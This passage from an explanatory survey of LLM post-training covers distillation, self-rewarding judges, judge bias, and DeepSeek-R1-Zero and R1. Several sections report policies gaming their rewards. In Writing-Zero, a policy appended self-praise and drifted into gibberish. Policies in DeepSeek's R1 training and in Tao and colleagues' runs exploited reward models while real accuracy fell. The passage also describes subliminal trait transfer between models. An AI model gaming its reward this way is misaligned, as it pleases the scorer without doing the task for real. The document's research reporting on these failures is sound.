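Later results also show that imitation can teach more than style. After SFT alone, OLMo 3 Think 7B solved 94.4% of the problems on MATH and 69.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 3 8B solved 95.1% and 74.0%. Ai2 used over forty times as many demonstrations as Alpaca, its demonstrations included the reasoning as well as the answer, and its base model was far stronger. Any of these could explain why the result differs from Alpaca's.

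The quality of the other model still limits the gain. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned their Tülu model on answers from Qwen models of different sizes, Tülu improved only if the Qwen model was already better.

### Errors and traits passed on by the teacher

Developers can remove a teacher's habits if they can recognize them in the data. Ettinger and colleagues deleted demonstrations that mentioned other AI developers, and some whose reasoning contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They also added 290 prompts about the model's identity. Confident factual errors are harder to filter because they look like any other answer.

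In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up some of another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student then became more likely to choose cats when asked for its favorite animal. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model.

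In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of this addition. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

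Given these findings, subliminal learning is unlikely to be a problem for Zephyr or OLMo 3, whose main teachers came from other model families and whose developers did not rely on LoRA. It is more plausible when a company uses one version of a model to write data for another version with the same base. The effect also appeared reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

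### Terms of use

A provider may also forbid using its model's outputs to train other models. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because the terms for text-davinci-003 prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI. LLaMA's license also ruled out commercial use. Databricks avoided OpenAI's restriction by having its employees write the data for Dolly 2.0.

Such restrictions can be hard to spot in public datasets, because many are assembled from older ones. Tülu 3's developers traced where each part came from. They left out ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online without agreeing to let them be used for training, and removed the part of UltraFeedback that drew on it. OLMo 3's developers also dropped examples with non-commercial or unclear licenses.

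However, a dataset's license is separate from the terms of the company whose model generated the text. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generated some of OLMo 3 Instruct's demonstrations, so a company that wants to train a commercial assistant on them would need to check both Ai2's license and OpenAI's current terms.

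## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a small human seed trains the first judge

Zephyr and Tülu 3 relied on OpenAI's models to judge answers. A developer with a base model and a small amount of human data can instead train its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University did this with the Llama 2 70B base model, using the same model to write answers and judge them. They hoped the judge would improve along with the policy, whereas a separate reward model stays the same until someone retrains it.

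### Judging as another instruction to follow

The method treats judging answers as another task the assistant can perform. The prompt contains a request, an answer and a grading scheme, and the model writes a short justification followed by a score from 0 to 5. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth if it is well organized and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth if it is expert and insightful, with nothing superfluous.

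A model trained only on demonstrations agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used this scheme. It agreed on only 26.6% with an earlier version, which described five grades of quality and asked the model to pick one.

Both kinds of seed data came from OpenAssistant. To teach the model to answer prompts, Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 English demonstrations that OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked best. To teach it to judge answers, they used prompts with several ranked answers. The volunteers had not written justifications or scores out of 5, so the researchers had the model trained on the 3,200 demonstrations write them. They kept its evaluations only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the volunteers had.

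The model writes and scores evaluations of answers that volunteers have ranked, and the researchers keep the evaluations as training examples only if the scores match the volunteers' order. For example, if the volunteers ranked answer A above answer B, the evaluations are kept when the model gives A 4 points and B 2, but discarded when it gives A 3 and B 4. This is rejection sampling applied to judgments. Because the filter checks only the scores, an evaluation can pass even if its reasoning is poor. The model gave so many answers a 4 that the researchers also removed some of the examples with that score, leaving 1,630 judging examples.

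Fine-tuning the base model on both sets produced the first self-rewarding model, M1. Its rankings matched human rankings on 78.7% of pairs, and its answers were about as good as those of the model trained on demonstrations alone.

### One prompt through the loop

Each round begins with a model writing new prompts from eight examples, as in Self-Instruct. For a prompt asking, say, how to keep a sourdough starter alive during a two-week vacation, M1 samples four answers and judges each one three times, because its scores vary between attempts.

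| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

Answer A becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one, and B and C go unused. If the highest and lowest averages were equal, the prompt would produce no pair. Averaging makes such ties rarer, which helps when a judge gives so many 4s.

M1's judgments produced 3,964 preference pairs, and training M1 on them with DPO produced M2. M2 then answered new prompts and judged its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M3.

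The rejected answers were essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers with perfect scores, the model won 29% of its comparisons with the model trained on demonstrations alone and lost 30%.

### What improved

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench: math, code and reasoning | MT-Bench: other subjects | GSM8K |
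|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 65.1% | – | 3.93 | 8.60 | 50.7% |
| M1 | 78.7% | 9.94% | 3.83 | 8.55 | 60.3% |
| M2 | 80.4% | 15.38% | 4.05 | 8.79 | 59.3% |
| M3 | 81.7% | 20.44% | 4.17 | 9.10 | 57.7% |

M3 had a higher win rate than Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.87%), which Meta had trained on far more human data. Its win rate was also twice that of the 70-billion-parameter Humpback (10.12%), which used a seed set of the same size from the same source.

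Some of this gain may come from length, since M3's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's and longer answers tend to receive better ratings. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions by a growing margin.

Most of the judge's improvement came from human data. Training on the filtered evaluations raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3. Those two rounds contained no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge still improved because a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging when instructed to.

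The training did not improve mathematics in the same way. M3 solved fewer GSM8K problems than M1, and the AlpacaEval win rate did not improve on math and logic questions. The judge can check a calculation only with the model's own knowledge, and OpenAssistant contains few reasoning tasks. The researchers concluded that their training mainly helped the model use what it already knew.

### Help from existing assistants

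The experiment used three assistants that had already been trained. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers from checkpoints saved every 200 steps, and these comparisons were used to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 judged most of the final results.

GPT-4's role did not affect the training. Llama 2-Chat contributed only instructions, and the self-rewarding models could probably have written those too. When Yuan and colleagues gave M1, M2 and M3 example instructions in 30 trials, all three wrote new ones every time. M2 and M3 often went on to answer them, so a program would have to cut off the answers. The researchers did not repeat the full training with the models' own instructions.

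Claude 2's role is harder to dismiss, because an outside judge could stop training before the model over-optimized for its own scores. A developer without an existing assistant to use as the judge could read sample answers instead, as LIMA did.

The paper also tests starting without the 1,630 judging examples. The model trained only on demonstrations often failed to write its scores in the required format, and when it did, the scores were mostly 4s. Most of the answers therefore went unused, and the same number of prompts produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The model still improved on its starting point, so demonstrations alone can start the loop, but it fell far behind M2 and M3.

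### Writing-Zero's judge

A judge that compares two answers at once can be misled by their order. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Writing-Zero* while building a judge for creative writing at Alibaba. They had about 200,000 preference pairs, including 30,000 about writing. They trained a conventional reward model on the whole set, used it to help select about 10,000 clear-cut writing pairs, and sampled 1,000 of these.

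The researchers showed each pair to Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and had it write principles, a critique and two scores. Claude favored the first answer about 60% of the time. The researchers kept a pair only if Claude scored the preferred answer higher in both orders. Half of the pairs passed, while a quarter would have passed by chance. They then fine-tuned the Qwen3-32B base model on those 500 pairs in both orders, which gave 1,000 judging examples.

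Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for scoring the preferred answer higher. To keep the judge from favoring one position, Jia and colleagues gave less weight to correct verdicts for the position it chose more often. If the judge prefers the first answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for a first answer counts 40/50, or 0.8 times, as much as normal, and a correct verdict for a second answer counts 1.2 times as much. The share of verdicts for one position settled near 50%, and the weighting made that share fluctuate less between batches.

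Another copy of the base model was trained with the finished judge, without SFT. The judge compared each answer with a randomly chosen answer from the same group. The table compares this policy, Writing-Zero, with one trained using the conventional reward model.

| Measure | Conventional reward model | Writing-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's score on the team's own writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
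| Average answer length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-justification in an answer | 417 | 58 |

The less accurate judge produced the better policy. The policy trained with the more accurate judge learned to append long explanations of how well it had met the request, and some of its answers became gibberish. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore does not fully predict how it will perform once a policy is trained to maximize its scores. The two runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

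Writing-Zero trained its policy without demonstrations, but its judge's initial training used critiques written by Claude and pairs selected by a conventional reward model. That reward model had been trained on all 200,000 preferences.

### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed the same order in training Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in 2025. During SFT, it used public and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt and then acted as a critic, comparing them in pairs against written rubrics.

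Some rubrics describe general qualities such as clarity. Others forbid particular tricks, including opening with a compliment to the user and explaining why the answer is good. The second of these spoiled the weaker policy in the Writing-Zero experiment. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for specific kinds of request.

Moonshot kept training the critic while the policy changed, using K2's latest answers to prompts with checkable rewards, such as math problems with known solutions. A known solution shows which of two answers is right without relying on the critic, so these prompts can correct the critic as well as the policy. The developers intend the improvement to carry over to writing and conversation, where no such check exists. They also warn that their rubrics may favor overconfident answers, because the rules penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong".

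### A weak model labels the rest

The first judge can be a separate model from the one in training, even a weak one. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on part of an existing set of human comparisons. These small models labeled the remaining pairs, and much larger models learned from the labels.

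The labels were not very accurate. On Anthropic's comparisons, the small models matched the human choice about 63% to 69% of the time. Afzali and colleagues therefore gave each pair a weight based on d, the difference between the labeler's scores for the two answers:

weight = 2σ(d) − 1

A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.10. The weight multiplies the pair's DPO loss, so pairs that the labeler scores almost equally have little influence.

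The method scored 70.3% with human labels for a fifth of Anthropic's comparisons, about 34,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO scored 69.7% with human labels for the entire set. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the one the model gave before preference training.

A gap of 0.6 points from single runs is effectively a tie, but matching the result at a fifth of the labeling cost is still useful. The advantage also varied between models. In a test with 30% of the labels, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 69.9%, compared with 71.9% with full human labels, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2%, compared with 72.7%.

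The labeler's poor accuracy is measured against human labels that are themselves noisy, which makes its ability to compete with people less surprising. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The human labels in this comparison also all counted equally, so some of the benefit may come from giving unclear pairs less weight rather than from better labels.

This method needs fewer labels but still requires existing prompts and answers. However, the labeler is never trained on its own output, so its mistakes do not feed back into it.

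### How the loop amplifies a judge's errors

In a self-rewarding loop, a judge's errors can carry over into later rounds. If M1 slightly overrates long answers, the answers it chooses for training M2 will tend to be long, and M2 will write longer ones. M2 is also the next judge, and nothing in its training corrects the bias toward length.

Under the formula behind DPO, a constant error can build up quickly. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some flaw, the judge overrates that flaw by 1 point, and β is 1. If each round starts from the previous round's model, then in the ideal case it multiplies the odds of the flaw by e, or about 2.7, and the flawed share rises from 10% to 23%, 45% and 69% in three rounds. If every round restarted from the original model, the share would stay at 23%. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also notes that errors from noisy labels can accumulate when each round updates the reference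 model.

Sampling more answers can make the problem worse, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues for mathematical reasoning. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large set partly selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose 3% of a policy's answers are wrong but receive the judge's top score. A set of four answers has about an 11% chance of containing at least one of these, and a set of 64 has about an 86% chance.

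*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage in models of about 7 billion parameters, starting with about 3,400 OpenAssistant demonstrations. Models of this size judged poorly when asked to write their judgments, so *CREAM* scored an answer by how much more likely the current model was to produce it than the original model was. It compared this self-judging with an external reward model that also had access to the correct answers. The figures are average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and math.

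| Model and judge | After SFT | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, judging itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, judging itself with CREAM's correction | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2, external judge | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3, judging itself | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, judging itself with CREAM's correction | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, external judge | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

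The weaker model lost more than 9 points when it learned from its own judgments but gained 10 when it learned from an external judge. The stronger model barely changed. The success of a self-rewarding loop thus seems to depend heavily on how good the first judge is, which may be why Yuan and colleagues succeeded with a 70-billion-parameter model.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this by proving that, under certain assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. However, the reward in its analysis is the probability that the model itself gives to an answer, and a model counts as failing if its most likely answer has a probability of one half or less. A model that is confidently wrong therefore counts as a success. The proof explains how self-rewarding training can become stable and consistent,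 but not how the model's judgments could come to agree with people's.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits mostly stay the same or fade when models train repeatedly on their own outputs, so amplification is not inevitable either. In some cases where a trait grew under ordinary fine-tuning, changing the random seed usually removed the effect. With repeated DPO, growth tended to come with a collapse into repeated fragments or strings of emojis, which a developer would notice. The growth disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model, as the calculation above would suggest. These results are less reassuring about small biases, such as a mild preference for long answers, because they are harder to spot than a collapse.

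### Correcting the judge

CREAM's correction uses disagreement between successive versions of the model as a warning. The current model and the previous one both rank five answers to each prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. Let C be the share of pairs that they order the same way, averaged over all prompts. The training loss is then

C × (DPO loss for the chosen answer) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the pair reversed)

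If C is 0.73, the model learns to prefer the chosen answer with 73% confidence, much as it would from Constitutional AI's soft labels. If C is 0.5, it learns to treat the two answers as equal. After the first round of self-judging, Llama 3 and its previous version agreed on only 39% of pairs without the correction, below the 50% expected by chance, and on 73% with it. Agreement with the correction rose to 92% after the next round. The method cannot detect errors that both versions share.

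*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, Meta-Rewarding, which trains the judge directly. The model also compares its own judgments, and the ones it rates higher become training data for judging. This gives the judge new examples after the human seed is used up, but the model's own ratings are still the only measure of a good judgment.

Developers can also target a known bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which DPO on an ordinary reward model's labels made answers longer and added bold text and paragraph breaks. Adjusting the reward model's neurons linked to such biases as it scored answers largely prevented this.

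In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train a judge without using its own judgments as training data. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, learns to write difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. The judge then trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's because only the Solver has been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. As in delta learning, these labels depend on an assumption about which answer is usually better.

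The policy kept improving for at least ten rounds with Qwen3 base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, while two earlier self-training methods declined after two rounds. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model already trained on preference data, so Chu and colleagues' description of the method as starting from "zero data" does not apply to the judge.

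## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1: starting without demonstrations, and with a few thousand

A program that compares an answer with a known solution stays the same as the policy changes, while a self-rewarding model's judgments can drift with the policy. Such programs are fairly easy to write for math and code. In January 2025, DeepSeek published two models trained mainly with checkable rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand long worked solutions. The reinforcement learning algorithm and most of its settings stayed the same, so comparing the two models is close to a natural experiment on the effect of the first SFT stage.

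### What R1-Zero started with

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The prompts were about 80,000 reasoning questions with answers that a program could check: 26,000 math problems from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 coding problems and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

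DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a one-paragraph template instead of demonstrations. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons about it before answering, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. It ends where the assistant's turn begins, so the base model continues from there. Anthropic's fourteen conversations worked similarly, but DeepSeek's template contains no examples.

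The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to putting the reasoning inside the tags. A response was accurate if it matched the known answer or, for code, passed a set of tests. DeepSeek used no reward model for these questions because it had seen policies exploit such models during long training runs.

DeepSeek deliberately skipped SFT. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers suspected that training on human solutions would limit the model, since people often leave out the steps where they check their work or change their minds.

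### Groups in which every answer fails

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against others to the same question. The policy writes 16 answers, and each receives an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving aside the format reward, suppose one of the 16 answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answer's advantage is 3.87, and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

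If answers are correct independently with probability p, the chance that all 16 fail is (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Chance that an answer is correct (p) | All 16 wrong | All 16 correct | Groups with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| 15.6% | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0% | 44% | 56% |

At the start of training, R1-Zero's accuracy was 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition. On the MATH benchmark, it began at about 55% on the hardest of five levels and 78% on the second hardest. The base model's accuracy was therefore well above the top row's for much of this material. At an average accuracy of 15.6%, the true share of all-wrong groups would be above 7%, because the problems vary in difficulty.

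The format reward may also have helped early on, because sixteen wrong answers still receive different rewards if only some of them use the tags. The model then learns the expected layout, which is part of what SFT usually teaches.

Large groups are practical here because a program grades the answers. At the 2% success rate, only 3.9% of pairs are informative, but a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer 28% of the time. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million graded answers, which is too many to pay people to label.

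The checker also affects how often the model appears to succeed. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to math problems that are hard to grade automatically, often because of their answer formats. The strictest checker recognized only 10.1% of the correct answers, while the best rule-based checker recognized 68.4%. With the strictest one, a model that was right 10% of the time would earn a reward only 1% of the time. In 85% of groups of 16 answers, every answer would be marked wrong, though every answer would actually be wrong in only 19% of groups. Demonstrations that teach the expected answer format could then help a lot, even if the model learned no math from them.

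### What R1-Zero learned, and what it did badly

By the end of training, R1-Zero's AIME accuracy had risen to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers and took the most common one. Its answers had also grown much longer. Words for checking and reconsidering, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

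*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the *Nature* version) concludes that the key to reasoning abilities is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. The result supports this for a strong base model. However, DeepSeek says that V3-Base was originally trained on a lot of math and code, including many examples of reasoning, and that this allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Although R1-Zero had no SFT stage, its base model had probably been trained on many worked solutions, some of them by OpenAI's models.

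R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. After the reasoning, it gave the user only the final result, without an explanation. It was also worse than the base model at following instructions, scoring 46.6% against 58.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model meets explicit requirements such as a given format. The reward covered only correct answers and the use of tags, so training did nothing to preserve other qualities.

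### Where R1's cold-start examples came from

DeepSeek created the cold-start data mainly to make the model more pleasant to use. The process combined R1-Zero's solutions with editing by people and by DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, which it had built on the same base model:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand reasoning questions.
2. Programs kept those with correct final answers and removed repetitive or mixed-language text.
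3. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more solutions. DeepSeek-V3 also polished the text, translated the reasoning into the language of the question and wrote a short explanation for the user.
5. People checked the rewritten solutions.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while the new examples reason in the first person singular. The developers caution that they engineered this vivid style and that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

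People edited and checked these examples but wrote little of the reasoning in them. The examples also depend on earlier preference training, because DeepSeek-V3 had already been trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is therefore much closer to a true cold start than R1.

### Comparing the two starts

After the cold-start SFT, DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, much as it had trained R1-Zero. It tested the model before and after this step.

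| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold-start SFT | R1 after SFT and reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Chinese high-school math olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
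| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

R1-Zero is most comparable to the model in the last column, since both had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model in the last column, which started from SFT, was much better at following instructions and at programming, equal on MATH-500, and worse on the two competitions and on science. Nearly all of its advantage in following instructions was already present after SFT.

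A few thousand good examples raised AIME accuracy to 59.0% (middle column), about 70% of the way from R1-Zero's starting point to its final score. But those examples recorded solutions that R1-Zero had found through reinforcement learning, so a developer starting from nothing could not have used them.

SFT may explain R1's lower competition scores, as DeepSeek's original hypothesis would suggest, but the two runs also differed in other ways. R1's answers were limited to 32,768 tokens during its first reinforcement learning stage, whereas R1-Zero improved sharply once its limit was twice that. R1's training took about 80 hours on 512 GPUs, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero. R1 also received an extra reward for the share of its reasoning written in the right language. A fair test would use the same length limits, rewards and number of steps for both starting points.

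DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model that had the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, and it performed equally well in math and slightly worse in coding. The cold-start examples had shown the model the desired behavior, but that behavior faded when training rewarded only other things. The KL penalty could do little to keep the policy close to its starting point, because the penalty was weak and DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference model.

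DeepSeek estimates that training cost $202,000 for R1-Zero and $82,000 for R1, and that creating the SFT data cost another $10,000. R1 depended on R1-Zero, which generated the solutions used to make R1's first training examples.

### R1's later stages and its preference rewards

DeepSeek next used the partly trained R1 to produce a larger set of demonstrations by rejection sampling. It kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. It then went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on the combined set.

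Preferences entered only in the final round of reinforcement learning. Two reward models scored answers to general requests:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. To reduce bias, the developers varied the order of the two answers and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. The model scored only the final answer, so that it would not interfere with the reasoning.
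- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. It scored the reasoning as well as the final answer.

This round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. When these rewards were used for more steps, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness reward model, and the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says preferences were also left until last because they were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

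The short preference stage coincided with large gains on tests that resemble ordinary use. Over the whole final round, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may be due to the GPT-4 judge's bias toward certain styles.

### Why R1-Zero does not settle the question for preferences

R1-Zero needed prompts with known answers and a base model that sometimes got them right. It didn't need comparisons, because its answers could be checked against the known ones. A request for a poem or advice has no correct answer to check against, so the developer still needs comparisons and a model whose answers are worth comparing. R1-Zero's success therefore does not show that open-ended preference training can skip SFT.

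For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek had people create demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* reports that human preferences are a less suitable target for reinforcement learning than math or code because they are subjective.

A reward model trained on existing comparisons can supply the reward when there is no answer key, as it did for Anthropic's later policies, which started from plain pretrained models. But a reward model is easier to exploit than an answer key. Tao and colleagues trained a policy with only a math reward model, on problems their checker could not grade. The average reward climbed from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero.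 On problems the checker could grade, the same reward model produced slower gains and no collapse, although the checker was not part of the reward.

### Warming up on the model's own answers

A developer who wants an SFT stage may not need a teacher or a predecessor such as R1-Zero. Tao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was often unstable when it started directly from their two base models. Qwen3-4B-Base mixed languages and wrote irrelevant text. OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base kept generating extra turns of the conversation, so its answers varied greatly in length.

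The researchers had each base model write its own demonstrations so that it would not learn from a stronger model. They kept answers that were correct, entirely in English and properly finished, and used only 2,000 of them for a short round of SFT. The table gives average accuracy on four math tests.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.3 | 16.9 |
| After SFT on its own filtered answers | 48.2 | 33.3 |
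| After reinforcement learning with a checker | 58.3 | 37.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with a checker and a reward model | 62.0 | 40.1 |

The weaker model gained 16.4 points from imitating its own best answers, and only another 4.3 from reinforcement learning with the checker. During imitation, it probably learned to finish an answer and stop, as GPT-3 did with Self-Instruct, since it is unlikely to have learned much new math from text it had written itself. Tao and colleagues do not report scores for runs without the imitation stage, so its effect on the final result is unknown.

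The last row comes from the researchers' main proposal, which also handles groups in which every answer is wrong. The checker first sorts the answers into right and wrong, and a reward model then ranks the answers within each set. In the version for easily checked problems, wrong answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A wrong answer therefore can never outscore a right one, but 16 wrong answers no longer all receive the same reward. Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. The method requires an already trained reward model.

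### When the warm-up itself does harm

Research agents often need SFT for a more basic reason. They must write tool commands in an exact format. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, the survey in which about half the tabulated papers skip SFT, describes the purpose of SFT as teaching the model to call tools correctly, read their results and move on to an answer. It also warns of exposure bias. During SFT, the model always continues from a demonstration's correct steps, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. An agent that handles each step correctly 95% of the time completes six in a row only 74% of the time.

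Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, encountered this problem with agents that answer questions about large images by repeatedly cropping and zooming in. They started from models that followed instructions but could not reliably write the crop commands. SFT taught the models these commands but lowered their average accuracy by 3 to 9 points compared with answering in one pass without the tool.

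The researchers also found that a low SFT loss was a poor guide to behavior, because checkpoints with a lower loss often cropped the same region repeatedly. They therefore tested each checkpoint on 20 held-out questions and selected one checkpoint based on how often it gave an answer, how often its crop commands were valid and how long its responses were. InstructGPT and LIMA had shown the opposite mismatch, with answers improving while the loss on held-out text got worse, so in both cases developers learn more from the model's outputs than from the loss.

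Chen and colleagues then tested how much the SFT recipe affects later training. Recipe A removed overlong and repetitive demonstrations, which left 6,057, and trained for five passes. Recipe B kept all 7,267, calculated the loss on only the first six turns, and trained for two passes. Both resulting models then went through the same reinforcement learning, once with a reward for correct answers alone and once with a reward that also included search quality.

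| Average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| After SFT | 31.4 | 39.8 |
| After SFT and rewards for correct answers | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| After SFT and rewards for correct answers and good searching | 44.3 | 49.0 |

With the simpler reward, reinforcement learning did not make up for Recipe A's worse start. The gap between the recipes was 8.5 points after SFT and 9.2 after reinforcement learning. With the richer reward, the final gap was 4.8 points. Recipe B did better even though it kept the repetitive examples that the researchers had removed from Recipe A because they led to loops. Fewer passes may have mattered more than cleaner data, but the recipes differ in three ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

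For the richer reward, one annotator spent about 28 hours finding the answers to 1,104 image questions while software recorded where the annotator looked and zoomed. A judge model compared each of the policy's successful searches with the annotator's and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Wrong answers always earned zero. The policy never saw the annotator's records, so they were not demonstrations. This reward can separate a careful search from a lucky guess even when every answer in a group is correct, but it does not help when all of them are wrong.

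Chen and colleagues also varied the first round of reinforcement learning while keeping the second the same. They trained one model on 400 questions with the richer reward and another on the same questions with a reward for correct answers alone. Both then trained on 600 more questions with the simpler reward. Averaged over three runs, this second round added 5.8 points to the first model's score and 0.9 to the second's. The researchers attribute the difference to the second model having learned from successes it reached by searching poorly, so it had fewer good habits for later rewards to reinforce.
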